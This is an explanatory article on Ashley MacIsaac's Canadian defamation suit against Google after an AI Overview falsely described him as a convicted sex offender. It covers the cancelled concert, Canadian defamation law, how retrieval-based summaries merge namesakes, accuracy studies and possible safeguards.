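# Ashley MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google over a false AI Overview

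## Background: AI Overviews, Ashley MacIsaac and defamation law in Canada

In December 2025 a Google search for the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac returned an AI-generated summary with false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet, and that he was on Canada's national sex offender registry. The Sipekne'katik First Nation, a Mi'kmaw community north of Halifax, confronted him with the summary, cancelled a concert he was about to give there, and later apologised publicly. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google for defamation in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, asking for $1.5 million. He dropped the suit on 29 July 2026, before any court had ruled on it, so it set no precedent. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that the notice of discontinuance, the document a plaintiff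 files to drop a case, gives no details, as is usual.

### What an AI Overview looks like

An AI Overview is a block of text near the top of Google's results page. Google's help page for the feature, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, describes it as a "snapshot with key information and links to dig deeper". The block appears below any paid listings and above the ordinary results, according to the technology publisher TechTarget, and readers can expand it to see more text, lists and images.

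For years before it introduced AI Overviews, Google showed short answers called featured snippets at the top of its results. A featured snippet is an extract from a single web page, while an AI Overview combines material from several sources into new text. A reader can check a snippet by opening the page and finding the same words there, but a sentence in an Overview may not appear on any of the pages linked beside it.

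Google's systems decide when to show an Overview, without the reader asking for one. In a separate document about its AI search features, Google explains that it designed them to appear where they add something to the ordinary results and where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". The search on MacIsaac's name still produced an Overview, so whatever test of confidence Google applied did not catch the error. Readers cannot switch the feature off. They can use a filter called "Web" to reduce the page to plain links, but they have to select it after running the search.

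Google warns in a notice accompanying AI Overviews that "AI responses may include mistakes", and states more bluntly on its help page that Overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises readers to check important information in more than one place, open the links, and try several versions of the same question. Readers can report a bad Overview using buttons at the bottom. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) recorded a small line on the results page in April 2025 telling readers to check important information. On 21 November, four weeks before the date of MacIsaac's concert, it recorded a much larger notice at the bottom of the Overview with the same advice. The larger notice was a test, so many users would not have seen it.

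The advice probably could not have helped MacIsaac much. The public cannot consult the national sex offender registry, so readers could not directly check that part of the summary. The convictions were harder still to dismiss because they were apparently real. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, MacIsaac told reporters that they came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. A careful reader who looked for a second source might have found one of those articles and taken it for confirmation.

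### Launch and reach

Google began showing AI Overviews to users in the United States on 14 May 2024. People soon shared many wrong answers, some of them on medical subjects. Google replied that most of the circulating screenshots were fake but admitted, as the technology site The Decoder reported, that some of the odd or wrong Overviews were real and arose mostly on uncommon searches. In the same response, which 9to5Google covered, the company argued that Overviews differ from chatbots because its language model works with its systems for ranking web pages, so that top search results support the text.

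The feature has since become one of the most widely read products of generative AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's developer conference in May 2026 that Overviews had more than 2.5 billion "monthly active users" (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). Since nobody can turn Overviews off, a user is presumably anyone whose search produces one. The figure is Google's own, and it does not measure how many summaries people read or how many of those were wrong.

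Canada is among the countries where AI Overviews is open to everyone. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that Google had combined AI Overviews with AI Mode, a conversational version of search, in a single product. Readers can now ask follow-up questions from the summary without starting a new search. Pichai gave no new user figure for AI Overviews on the call.

### Ashley MacIsaac

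MacIsaac was 50 when the false summary came to light. He comes from Cape Breton Island in Nova Scotia, where Scottish settlers brought a fiddle tradition that continues today, and he grew up among relatives who played the music. In *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation*, Godin remembers him as a curly-haired boy of eleven who won the prizes at a fiddling contest near Halifax, including those for adults.

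MacIsaac became famous in the mid-1990s by playing traditional Celtic tunes in a loud, fast rock style, to which he later added hip-hop. His 1995 album *Hi™ How Are You Today?* went double platinum in Canada, and he won three Juno Awards, the country's main music prizes, in 1996 and 1997. He now lives in Windsor, Ontario, and still performs. A false criminal record is an especially direct threat to a touring musician, since people who book concerts are likely to look up the performer first.

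Global News found no real trouble with the law in MacIsaac's past apart from one case in Saskatchewan in 2001, when a judge gave him an absolute discharge for possessing marijuana. In Canada, an absolute discharge means that the court finds a person guilty but enters no conviction, so the case did not make MacIsaac a convicted offender. Possession of cannabis has been legal for adults in Canada since 2018.

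### What a defamation plaintiff must prove

Defamation is the civil wrong of communicating to others a statement that damages a person's reputation. Most of Canada follows the common law on defamation, which judges have built up case by case, originally in England. Quebec's courts instead apply a civil code, under which the plaintiff has to show that the defendant was at fault. MacIsaac sued in Ontario and lost his concert in Nova Scotia, both common-law provinces.

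The Supreme Court of Canada restated the common-law test for defamation in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). Peter Grant, an Ontario businessman, wanted to build a private golf course on his lakefront property. The Toronto Star printed an article in which a neighbour suggested that Grant's political connections had already settled the matter. Grant sued and a jury awarded him $1.475 million, but the Supreme Court held that a new trial was needed because it had decided to recognise a new defence for publishers. Before discussing that defence, the court set out what any plaintiff must prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning as more likely than not.

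The words must be defamatory, meaning that a reasonable person who read them would be likely to form a lower opinion of the plaintiff. The reasonable person is hypothetical, so the plaintiff does not have to produce a real reader who thought less of him. A list of convictions for sexual offences, one of them involving a child, easily meets this test. Courts read a publication as a whole, so Google could argue that a reasonable reader who has seen its warning notice treats everything above it as provisional. That argument looks weak against a statement of fact about a named man, because a general warning that mistakes occur does not tell the reader which sentence is wrong. In this case, a band council took the statement seriously enough to cancel a concert.

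The words must also refer to the plaintiff. This can be disputed when facts about one person are attached to another, because the publisher may have meant only the first person. In the English case *Newstead v. London Express Newspaper* (1940), a newspaper had reported that Harold Newstead, a thirty-year-old Camberwell man, was a bigamist. That was true of one Harold Newstead of Camberwell, but another Camberwell man of the same name and about the same age sued. The Court of Appeal held that the newspaper could be liable to him even though it had never meant him and its story was accurate about the other man. MacIsaac would have been in a stronger position than the second Newstead because he did not have to show that readers might confuse him with a stranger. As Godin describes it, the false information appeared in the fiddler's own biography.

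Finally, the words must have been published, which in defamation law means only that they reached at least one person other than the plaintiff. The First Nation's decision to cancel shows that someone other than MacIsaac read the summary. It is much harder to determine whether Google published it, because software assembled the text from other people's pages.

### What the court presumes, and what the defendant must prove

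Once a plaintiff has established those points, the court presumes that the statement was false and that it did damage. Google would therefore have had the burden of proving that MacIsaac was a sex offender. He would not have needed to show a financial loss to win, because written defamation counts as libel. Spoken defamation, called slander, usually does require such proof. The cancelled concert would still have been useful evidence for deciding how much money to award.

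The plaintiff does not have to prove fault either. A defendant can be liable even if it meant no harm and was careful. This rule, called strict liability, matters a good deal for text written by a machine. Presumably nobody at Google chose to call MacIsaac a sex offender, or knew about the summary before he complained. If the law required fault, he would have to show what the company did wrong in building or supervising its system, and most of the evidence for that is inside Google.

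The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Grant* that these presumptions have critics. They mainly object that a publisher with good grounds for believing a story may be unable to prove it in court years later, and so may not publish things the public ought to know. On the other side, a person who is falsely accused often cannot prove a negative, and a lost reputation is hard to repair. The court did not change what a plaintiff must prove, but it broadened the defences available to publishers.

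Truth is the oldest defence in defamation law, but it would have had no chance of succeeding on these facts. Fair comment protects opinions on matters of public interest if they rest on true facts, but a statement that a man has a criminal conviction is not an opinion. Privilege protects statements made on certain occasions when people need to speak freely. For example, it is absolute for testimony in court but qualified for an employer's reference, which loses protection if made with malice.

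In *Grant*, the court created the defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest, which can protect a publisher whose facts turn out to be wrong. The subject must be of public interest, and the publisher must have been diligent in trying to verify the allegation. In judging diligence, courts consider factors such as the seriousness of the allegation, the urgency of the matter, the reliability of the source, and whether the publisher sought the plaintiff's side of the story. The defence is open to anyone who publishes in any medium, including bloggers, so a search company could in principle rely on it. But it was made for people who check a story before they publish it. Google would have had to argue that automatic ranking and filtering amount to diligence, even though the accusation was extremely serious and nobody had asked MacIsaac about it before it appeared.

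## December 2025: the false summary and the cancelled concert

MacIsaac was in Nova Scotia for a run of Christmas shows when he learned of the false summary. The Carleton, a Halifax music venue, offered tickets for a second seasonal concert on Tuesday 16 December because the first had sold out at once, according to its event listing, *Ashley MacIsaac*. Godin reported in the Cape Breton Post that MacIsaac had offered to headline the concert at Sipekne'katik First Nation on Friday 19 December to support Indigenous people in a dispute with the provincial government over constitutional rights and self-government.

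### The week of the cancellation

MacIsaac alleged in his statement of claim that community members had seen AI Overviews describing him as a sex offender and had complained (National Post, *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup*, 2026). He recalled for CTV News that the chief then messaged him, "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions" (quoted in Townsend, *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*). MacIsaac said he had no idea what convictions the chief meant. The wording of the message comes only from his memory, but it fits the explanation that the First Nation later gave.

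The exact day of the message is uncertain. *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (The Globe and Mail, 2025) reports that MacIsaac was still arranging the concert when he heard that the leadership had changed its mind. He posted about the false summary on social media the same week. By Thursday 18 December someone had apparently found where the accusation came from, since the newspaper described a search that day combining his name with a town connected to the other man.

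On the Friday of the cancelled concert, the First Nation apologised to MacIsaac by letter. Its executive director, Stuart Knockwood, wrote on behalf of the chief and council that the situation resulted from "mistaken identity caused by an AI error". He expressed regret for the harm to MacIsaac's reputation, livelihood and sense of personal safety. The First Nation also told MacIsaac he would be welcome to perform there in the future.

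The First Nation then apologised publicly in an online post. In the extract that Godin printed, it attributed its decisions to "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" and recognised that the incident might have affected community members as well. The two apologies are the best evidence that the Overview caused the cancellation, because they come from the people who cancelled and do not make them look good. It is unclear who ran the search, how many people complained, or whether anyone tried to check the result before the chief wrote to MacIsaac, because the apologies do not cover this and the First Nation's representatives did not respond when The Globe and Mail asked for comment.

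Clifton van der Linden, a McMaster University professor who has studied AI-generated misinformation, told the newspaper that search engines were changing "from information navigators to narrators", and that there was evidence that ordinary users see AI summaries as authoritative, which might explain why people don't check them. That seems to be what happened here. The council could hardly ignore a warning that a sex offender was about to perform in its community, but calling MacIsaac before deciding would at least have given him a chance to dispute the claim.

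MacIsaac played the Marigold Centre in Truro, also in central Nova Scotia, on Sunday 21 December. The first press reports came on Tuesday 23 December, from The Globe and Mail and from the national news agency, The Canadian Press, which published *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). The public broadcaster's CBC News followed that afternoon with *Ashley MacIsaac concert cancelled after AI wrongly accuses him* (2025).

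MacIsaac told reporters that he had spoken to a lawyer but could not afford a lawsuit that might take years, and that he would go ahead if someone took the case for free. When CBC News reached him on Christmas Eve, he said that law firms across the country had already contacted him about taking it for free, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Wrongly Accused a Musician of Being a Sex Offender*.

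He also wanted to reschedule the concert, though not right away. In the interview Global News published, he said people had shared the false story so widely that he did not think the correct information could spread as far within a week. He did not want to draw negative attention to the community by returning too soon.

### The wording of the summary

Neither a screenshot nor the full text of the original Overview appears to be public. The only direct quotation is in The Globe and Mail, which reported that the search on 18 December returned a result containing the words "convicted of sexual assault". This quotation does not depend on MacIsaac's account, but the search query included the other man's town, so the result may differ from what people at Sipekne'katik read.

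Everything else about the content comes from MacIsaac, first by telephone and later through his lawyer. The fullest list is in the statement of claim. As the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM reported in a Canadian Press story of 4 May 2026, MacIsaac alleged that the summary falsely attributed these things to him:

- a conviction for sexual assault
- a conviction for internet luring involving a child
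- a conviction for assault causing bodily harm
- a listing on the national sex offender registry

The list of convictions may be incomplete, because CKOM introduced it with the words "a series of offences including". National Post, which also drew on the statement of claim, reported that the summary gave the registry listing's length as 20 years.

In December MacIsaac had given reporters a slightly different list of the false convictions: sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor. The two lists probably describe the same text. In Canadian criminal law, luring means communicating with a child online or by telephone to make a sexual offence easier to commit, even if the two never meet. Someone summarising that charge from memory could easily call it an attempt to assault a minor. "Assaulting a woman" could likewise be a loose description of the assault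 causing bodily harm or of the sexual assault.

The later list deserves more weight because Ontario courts expect a defamation plaintiff to set out the words he complains of, so his lawyer had reason to be precise. The document may well contain the Overview's exact text, but press reports repeat only fragments of it.

The people who complained, the chief and MacIsaac may also have read somewhat different versions of the Overview. Google generates Overviews in response to particular searches, and the results for MacIsaac's name were changing from day to day that week. National Post referred to AI Overview "descriptions", in the plural, when it summarised what community members had seen.

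### Conflicts between the accounts

Reports differ on how closely the other man's name matches MacIsaac's. Townsend, writing for the music magazine Mixmag, described him as someone "of the same name", and Godin called the name similar. The Globe and Mail reported that he shares only the surname and appears to live in Newfoundland and Labrador. The Canadian Press and National Post also gave only the surname as the match. The surname-only version is much better supported, because The Globe and Mail was able to connect the man with a particular town, whereas Mixmag relied on other outlets' coverage. The difference matters in judging the error, because if only the surnames match, a reader who saw both full names would have had an obvious reason to doubt that they belonged to one person.

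The accounts conflict more sharply on whether Google apologised. The Canadian Press wrote in its short report of 23 December that, according to MacIsaac, the company had apologised. The agency's longer report of the same day, which Global News carried, omits that sentence and includes a statement from Google that contains no apology. MacIsaac alleged in the lawsuit that Google never apologised or contacted him.

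The evidence favours the lawsuit's claim that Google did not apologise, although no court tested that claim. MacIsaac was the only source for the supposed apology, and he later alleged the opposite in a court filing. None of Google's reported comments includes an apology. It is not known how the sentence about one got into the agency's first report. MacIsaac may have mistaken a message from Google for an apology, or the agency may have confused Google with the First Nation, which had apologised. The agency left the sentence out of its fuller story, which suggests that its editors could not vouch for it.

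### The harms MacIsaac described

The cancelled concert is the only loss that somebody other than MacIsaac has confirmed. The direct financial loss is unclear but may have been small, because he had offered to play in support of a cause and Godin does not mention a fee. MacIsaac talked more about his safety. He told The Globe and Mail that a victim of sexual assault might read the false information, be distressed by it and confront him.

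In May 2026, he said in the interview that CKOM published that he had felt "tangible fear" when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary, because of what Google had labelled him. He did not name the show, but the concert in Truro fits the timing. He added that he did not know how long the label would follow him. Nobody is reported to have threatened or approached him, but the fear was reasonable for a performer who had just seen a community's leaders believe the accusation.

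He also worried about crossing borders. "I could have been at a border and put in jail", he told The Canadian Press in December. American border agents had been paying more attention to travellers' social media, and he feared they might refuse him entry for concerts. Neither happened. Jail seems unlikely, because border officers can check police records, which would have shown no such convictions, but a long interview or a missed concert is more plausible.

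The weakest claim is MacIsaac's speculation, in an interview published by Global News, that the misinformation might have been why a concert in Mexico fell through earlier in 2025. He offered no evidence that the Mexican promoters had seen an Overview about him, and it is unclear whether the false summary existed by then. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, dates *Incident 1316* to 19 December, but that is the day the December concert was planned for. The summary was online before then, and it is not known when it first appeared.

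MacIsaac also worried that other promoters or venues might have searched his name, believed what they read and decided not to book him. He would probably never have found out, since people rarely explain why they did not make an offer. He discovered the error because the chief's message gave the reason. He advised other people to check whether search results about them contain information about someone else.

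### Google's statement and the corrected results

Wendy Manton, a spokesperson for Google Canada, gave the company's public response in December in an email to The Globe and Mail. She wrote that Search, including AI Overviews, changes frequently to show the most helpful information. She added that when problems arise, for example if Google's features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", the company uses them to improve its systems and may take action under its policies.

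The statement, as newspapers quoted it, was general enough to fit almost any complaint about an Overview. It did not mention MacIsaac, acknowledge that the claims about him were false or explain what Google had done about them. National Post later reported that a spokesperson had also pointed out at the time that the results linking MacIsaac to the offences no longer appeared.

The false claims did not all disappear at once. On 18 December, a search for MacIsaac's name and the other man's town still returned the false claim that he had been convicted, but that result was gone by the time The Globe and Mail published its story. By 23 December, a search for his name alone no longer produced an AI-generated biography. Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview* pointed out that nobody can predict every way someone might phrase a search about them.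 MacIsaac could therefore confirm that a particular search no longer returned the accusation, but not that every possible search had stopped doing so.

By early May 2026 the Overviews had changed again. National Post found that searches including MacIsaac's name now produced summaries mentioning the earlier error. A search for the other man's sexual offences returned a warning that people had wrongly linked them to MacIsaac. Google did not respond when the newspaper asked for another comment, so it is unclear whether the company made a specific correction. The summaries may have changed without one, because by then the system had many news articles about the mix-up to summarise.

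The new text is accurate, and the warning appears where a reader is most likely to confuse the two men. It also means someone who looks up MacIsaac for his music may learn for the first time that he was falsely accused.

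## How an AI Overview can confuse two people with similar names

Google has not published a diagnosis of the MacIsaac error. Its spokesperson's remark about misread web content and missed context was stock wording that had appeared in much the same form in Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), nine months before the concert. Any explanation therefore has to start from Google's descriptions of how the system normally works and fill the gaps with research on similar systems.

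### From the search to the summary

When someone searches, Google's systems first decide whether to show an Overview. Google tries not to show them for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, or for "data voids", which are searches where the web has little good information. A search for a well-known fiddler's name doesn't obviously fit either description.

The language model then writes extra searches related to the original one, and the system runs them at the same time, a process Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might add a search for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Nikola Todorovic, a search director at Google, said on a podcast that fan-out happens in AI Overviews as well as AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal.

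Google's ranking systems then retrieve relevant pages from its index of the web, and the model bases its text on those pages instead of relying only on its training. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model is a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, and works alongside the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of people, places and things. Google made Gemini 3 the default model for Overviews on 27 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), so an older version probably generated the one about MacIsaac.

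Finally, the system attaches links to pages that support the text.

Google does not disclose how much of each page Gemini receives, or whether any step checks who a page is about. The links in an AI Overview may not show what the model read. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the AI startup Oumi, in its tests of AI Overviews, had to assume that Gemini receives the title, address and highlighted passage of every linked page. The model may also use other parts of those pages, or pages that the reader never sees. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, could not rule out that the system writes the answer first and looks for matching links afterwards.

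### How two people become one

A mix-up can first happen during retrieval, when ranking systems look for pages relevant to a search. Relevance is a matter of degree, and a court report about a man named MacIsaac in Atlantic Canada has a lot in common with a search for a fiddler named MacIsaac from Atlantic Canada. Google's systems handle synonyms and general meaning as well as exact words, but a page can be close in meaning to a search and still concern a different person.

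News stories make this worse because they usually give someone's full name once and only the surname after that, so a passage from the middle may not contain the first name. Google tells website owners that its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. If Gemini received only part of the article about the other man, that part may not have included the detail that distinguished him from the fiddler.

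None of Google's published descriptions mentions a step that confirms two pages are about the same person. The Knowledge Graph could help, but a man known only from local court reports may not have an entry in it. The model then has to turn whatever it received into one readable summary, which for a name is naturally a biography.

Here is an invented example with two passages from different web pages:

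> Lena Harcastle, an accordionist from Port Ellery, released her third album in 2019.

> Harcastle pleaded guilty to fraud in 2016. The judge ordered repayment of $80,000.

The second passage comes from a report whose opening line names Martin Harcastle, a roofer. If the opening line does not reach the model, it might write this:

> Lena Harcastle is an accordionist from Port Ellery who released her third album in 2019. Harcastle pleaded guilty to fraud in 2016 and had to repay $80,000.

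Suppose a program now checks the summary one sentence at a time. Both sentences pass, since the album is on the first page and the guilty plea is on the second. Google argues that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other systems might, since they show only information that good web results support. That rule is a sensible protection against made-up facts, but this summary follows it and still accuses an innocent woman of fraud.

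Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, propose a way to measure this problem. A common accuracy score splits a text into small facts and counts the share that at least one source supports. The Harcastle summary contains five: she is an accordionist, she comes from Port Ellery, she released a third album in 2019, she pleaded guilty to fraud in 2016, and she had to repay $80,000. All five have a source, so the score is 100%. Their method first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then finds the real person who best fits the group and checks every fact against that person's page alone. Lena's page supports three of the five, so the score falls to 60%.

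A more careful version of the ordinary check would also catch this example. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) replaced pronouns with full names before comparing each claim with the full text of the linked pages. This method would compare the claim "Lena Harcastle pleaded guilty" with an article that names Martin. It would fail if both people were called Lena Harcastle. MacIsaac apparently shared only a surname with the other man, so comparing full names might well have exposed the error. Google has not said whether it makes any such comparison.

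The model can make errors even when it has the right page, so missing context does not explain every mistake. The New York Times found an Overview that said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member. The example appears in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article.

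### Research on shared names

Researchers had described this weakness well before December 2025. Chiang and Lee took 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and had language models write biographies from five retrieved passages. One model combined two men called Dick Hanley, giving a swimmer's year of birth and a football figure's date of death. Human checkers scored 100 biographies from each of three models. A version of Meta's Llama got 94.8% on the ordinary score but 78.4% on the identity-aware score, which takes into account whether the facts belong to the same person. Each of its biographies appeared to describe one person, but on average they drew on 1.7. ChatGPT scored higher on both measures, at 98.3% and 92.1%.

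*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) is a set of 36,098 questions about people, places and things that share a name. The worst kind of answer, which the paper calls a "merged answer", combines facts about different namesakes. When asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate, one model combined Felix Grundy with Joseph R. Grundy and gave a single senator two terms a century apart. GPT-4 gave a complete answer that kept the namesakes separate on 58% of questions, but only after seeing two worked examples. The models did much better when they received one correct document at a time, which suggests that they could read each document well enough but had trouble keeping the documents separate.

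Those models are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about the Gemini version that Google used in December 2025. But the problem persisted in later, harder tests. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tested models on retrieved documents that mixed shared names with misinformation and irrelevant text, which is closer to the open web. With the paper's own method for resolving conflicts, one model answered 52.7% of questions correctly when shared names were the main difficulty, but 26.4% on the mixed set. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a catalogue of such failures, includes a case close to MacIsaac's, in which a model reading a court judgment wrongly combined facts about two defendants.

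*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,600 questions that take several steps to answer, half of which involve an ambiguous name. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced exactly the right set of answers for 13% of the questions with an ambiguous name and 21% of the rest. Both kinds of question are hard, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

The most encouraging result for newer models is in *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test based on historical figures from the Mongol world that includes five pairs of different people with identical names. All five models got every pair wrong when given only the names, which contain no clue that the people are different. When the models also received sourced details such as dates and family ties, four of them, including a version of Gemini, got every pair right. Five pairs is a tiny sample, but the result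 suggests that a current model can tell two people apart when it's given details that distinguish them, which makes the choice of passages at least as important as the choice of model.

### How often AI Overviews are wrong

Oumi ran the best-known accuracy test at the request of The New York Times. It asked Google Search 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, a test set built by OpenAI, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The share of accurate answers rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. The Star reported that the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%, which made it harder for readers to confirm a correct answer from the links.

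In Webb's more detailed breakdown of 1,609 of the Gemini 3 Overviews, about 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the linked pages. Oumi judged an Overview correct if it answered the question asked, whatever else it contained, so one that correctly answered a question about MacIsaac's birthplace and then added a false conviction would count as correct.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models get nearly the same result, within about three percentage points, on Google's own corrected version of the test. That addresses the wrong answers but not whether the test reflects ordinary searches. Oumi also has a commercial interest here because it sells tools for building models like the one it used to check the links.

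From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American queries and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 3.4% for two-word queries, the usual length of a person's name, and 47.9% for questions beginning with "who". They then used a language model to compare 98,020 claims with the linked pages, and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. Most of these claims did not appear on any linked page. A linked page contradicted 2.7% of all claims, and the pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers could not read linked social media posts. If those posts supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

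Health questions produced worse results. Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 of them to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026, and 96.4% returned an Overview. They estimate that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a link, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. For 2,065 of the Overviews, physicians had listed in advance specific inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of these Overviews made such a claim. The percentages are rough because the questions were longer than typical searches and another language model did the grading. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, examined 1,508 searches on baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, it found that the vast majority of Overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

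Agnoli and colleagues also found practically no relationship between how well the links supported an Overview and how accurate it was. Overviews without links scored about as well as those with them. One explanation they offer is that Gemini answers many health questions largely from its training. It is less likely to do so for an obscure criminal case, but a mix-up could in principle begin in the model's training rather than in the pages it retrieved.

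None of these studies counted how often an Overview attributes one person's history to another, so the rate of such mix-ups is unknown. Some would have passed the studies' checks as supported claims, for the reason the Harcastle example shows.

Even a very low rate of confusion would produce many false summaries at Google's scale. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to The Star. If 13.7% of them produce an Overview, as in the sample that Xu and colleagues collected, that makes 685 billion Overviews a year. If one in every 100,000 of those confused two people, there would be 6.85 million false summaries a year, or nearly 19,000 a day. The one-in-100,000 rate is invented for illustration, and the sample used trending American queries, which may not resemble searches in general. Many of the false summaries would also be about the same person, since everyone who searches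 that name may get a similar text.

Published estimates of Google's total errors depend just as heavily on their assumptions. The New York Times article reports tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which fits a 9% error rate if every search produces an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, reports up to 225 billion a year, which fits the same error rate if half of all searches produce one. If only 13.7% do, the total is about 62 billion a year.

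### Safeguards and their costs

MacIsaac later alleged in his lawsuit that Google had designed the feature defectively, so it matters whether a safer design was available and what it would have cost.

The most direct remedy is to link each page to a unique person before the model writes anything. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a large database of facts, extracted from a language model, that gives every person or thing its own identifier. The system was right 98% of the time when it merged entries with the same name, and 91% of the time when it matched differently worded names to one person or thing. Deciding whether "Harcastle" in a court report means Lena Harcastle looks more like the second, harder task, because it requires matching a partial name to a full one.

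Telling people with similar names apart would be harder still on the open web. Chiang and Lee point out that identifying someone who has no Wikipedia page can require matching scattered profiles, which may contain too little information. This also raises a privacy problem. To avoid attributing the other MacIsaac's convictions to the fiddler, Google would need some record of who the other man is, so it might end up building profiles of private people that include their criminal histories.

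Checking whether a name is ambiguous, and stopping if it is, takes less computation. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles a person's public work into instructions for AI agents, does this with one web search and one call to a language model. If several notable people share the name, the user chooses between them. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) treats asking the user as the only way to find the right target when several candidates remain plausible.

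Models differ in how readily they ask for clarification before answering. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), one OpenAI model held back its answer until the user clarified the question in 66 of 105 Irish queries. Three other models answered anyway, sometimes about Ohio, presumably because it also has a Dublin. For Google, checking for ambiguity would mean extra computing on a huge number of searches and an extra step for users who expect an immediate answer. A check on the search terms alone might not have helped MacIsaac, because "Ashley MacIsaac" clearly refers to one well-known fiddler and the confusion seems to have come from a surname on a retrieved page.

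Google could also withhold criminal allegations about named people from Overviews. It already limits Overviews on sensitive topics, and Xu and colleagues found Overviews on only 7.5% of political queries and 9.6% of queries about law and government. But filtering by query would not stop an error like this one, because a musician's name is not a sensitive query. Google would have to check the finished summary and remove the accusation before showing it.

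People have good reasons to look up a politician's corruption conviction or a financial adviser's fraud, and a complete ban would make that harder, though they would still find the news stories in the ordinary results. A narrower rule could allow the allegation only if the source gives the person's full name and at least one other matching detail, such as age or occupation. That would block some true statements, but it is a modest requirement for telling the public that someone is a sex offender.

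The simplest safeguard is to show only links when the system has low confidence in its answer, as Google said the early version of AI Mode would generally do. This depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and a merged biography may read as smoothly as a correct one. Google could instead show only links for every search on a person's name. A reader might still confuse the two MacIsaacs, but would see separate headlines from separate pages.

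Users would lose the convenience of a summary, though how much they value it is disputed. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without increasing user satisfaction. Google says people who use Overviews are more satisfied with their results, but gives no figures.

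## February 2026: what the lawsuit claimed

In December 2025, MacIsaac told reporters that he could not afford a lawsuit that might take years. By February 2026, he had a lawyer, Gabriel Latner of the Toronto firm Advocan LLP, and had filed a statement of claim against Google LLC in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. The press first reported the lawsuit on 4 May. No full copy of the claim appears to be online, so the best sources for its wording are the excerpts The Canadian Press and National Post quoted that day.

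### The sums and MacIsaac's reasons

MacIsaac sought $500,000 in general damages for harm to his reputation, $500,000 in aggravated damages for the added injury Google's conduct caused him, and $500,000 in punitive damages. National Post described the total as "at least" $1.5 million. Ontario courts award damages in Canadian dollars, but some foreign outlets mistook the figure for US dollars. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* converted it to €1.27 million, roughly a third too high.

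MacIsaac told National Post that offers of legal help had come from around the world after the first news stories. He stuck with Latner, who had contacted him first and was married to a Cape Bretoner. "I figured that's good enough for me," he said. The reports do not say whether Latner was working for free.

MacIsaac said he was used to human reporters "taking an angle" on him, but this time one of the largest companies in the world had labelled him a sex offender, and the courts seemed the only way forward. He also asked whether Google had done anything to stop the same thing happening to people without his public profile, "Joe Smith or whoever else". His concern is fair, because national newspapers covered his story within a week, while someone unknown might never get a reporter interested. He uses AI himself and did not object to it in general, but thinks it needs guardrails.

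None of the reports mentions MacIsaac asking the court to order Google to change the feature, so the suit could have helped Joe Smith only indirectly, by setting a precedent or making such errors expensive. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer with more than 40 years' experience who was not involved in the case, told National Post that for Google, compensating the people it harms "is – and should be – a cost of doing business".

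### No defence on record

In May, Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reported that Google had not filed a response. Ridder, who reported the end of the suit in August, mentioned no defence and wrote that no court had tested any of the claims. Google probably never filed a defence, but only the court file could confirm this.

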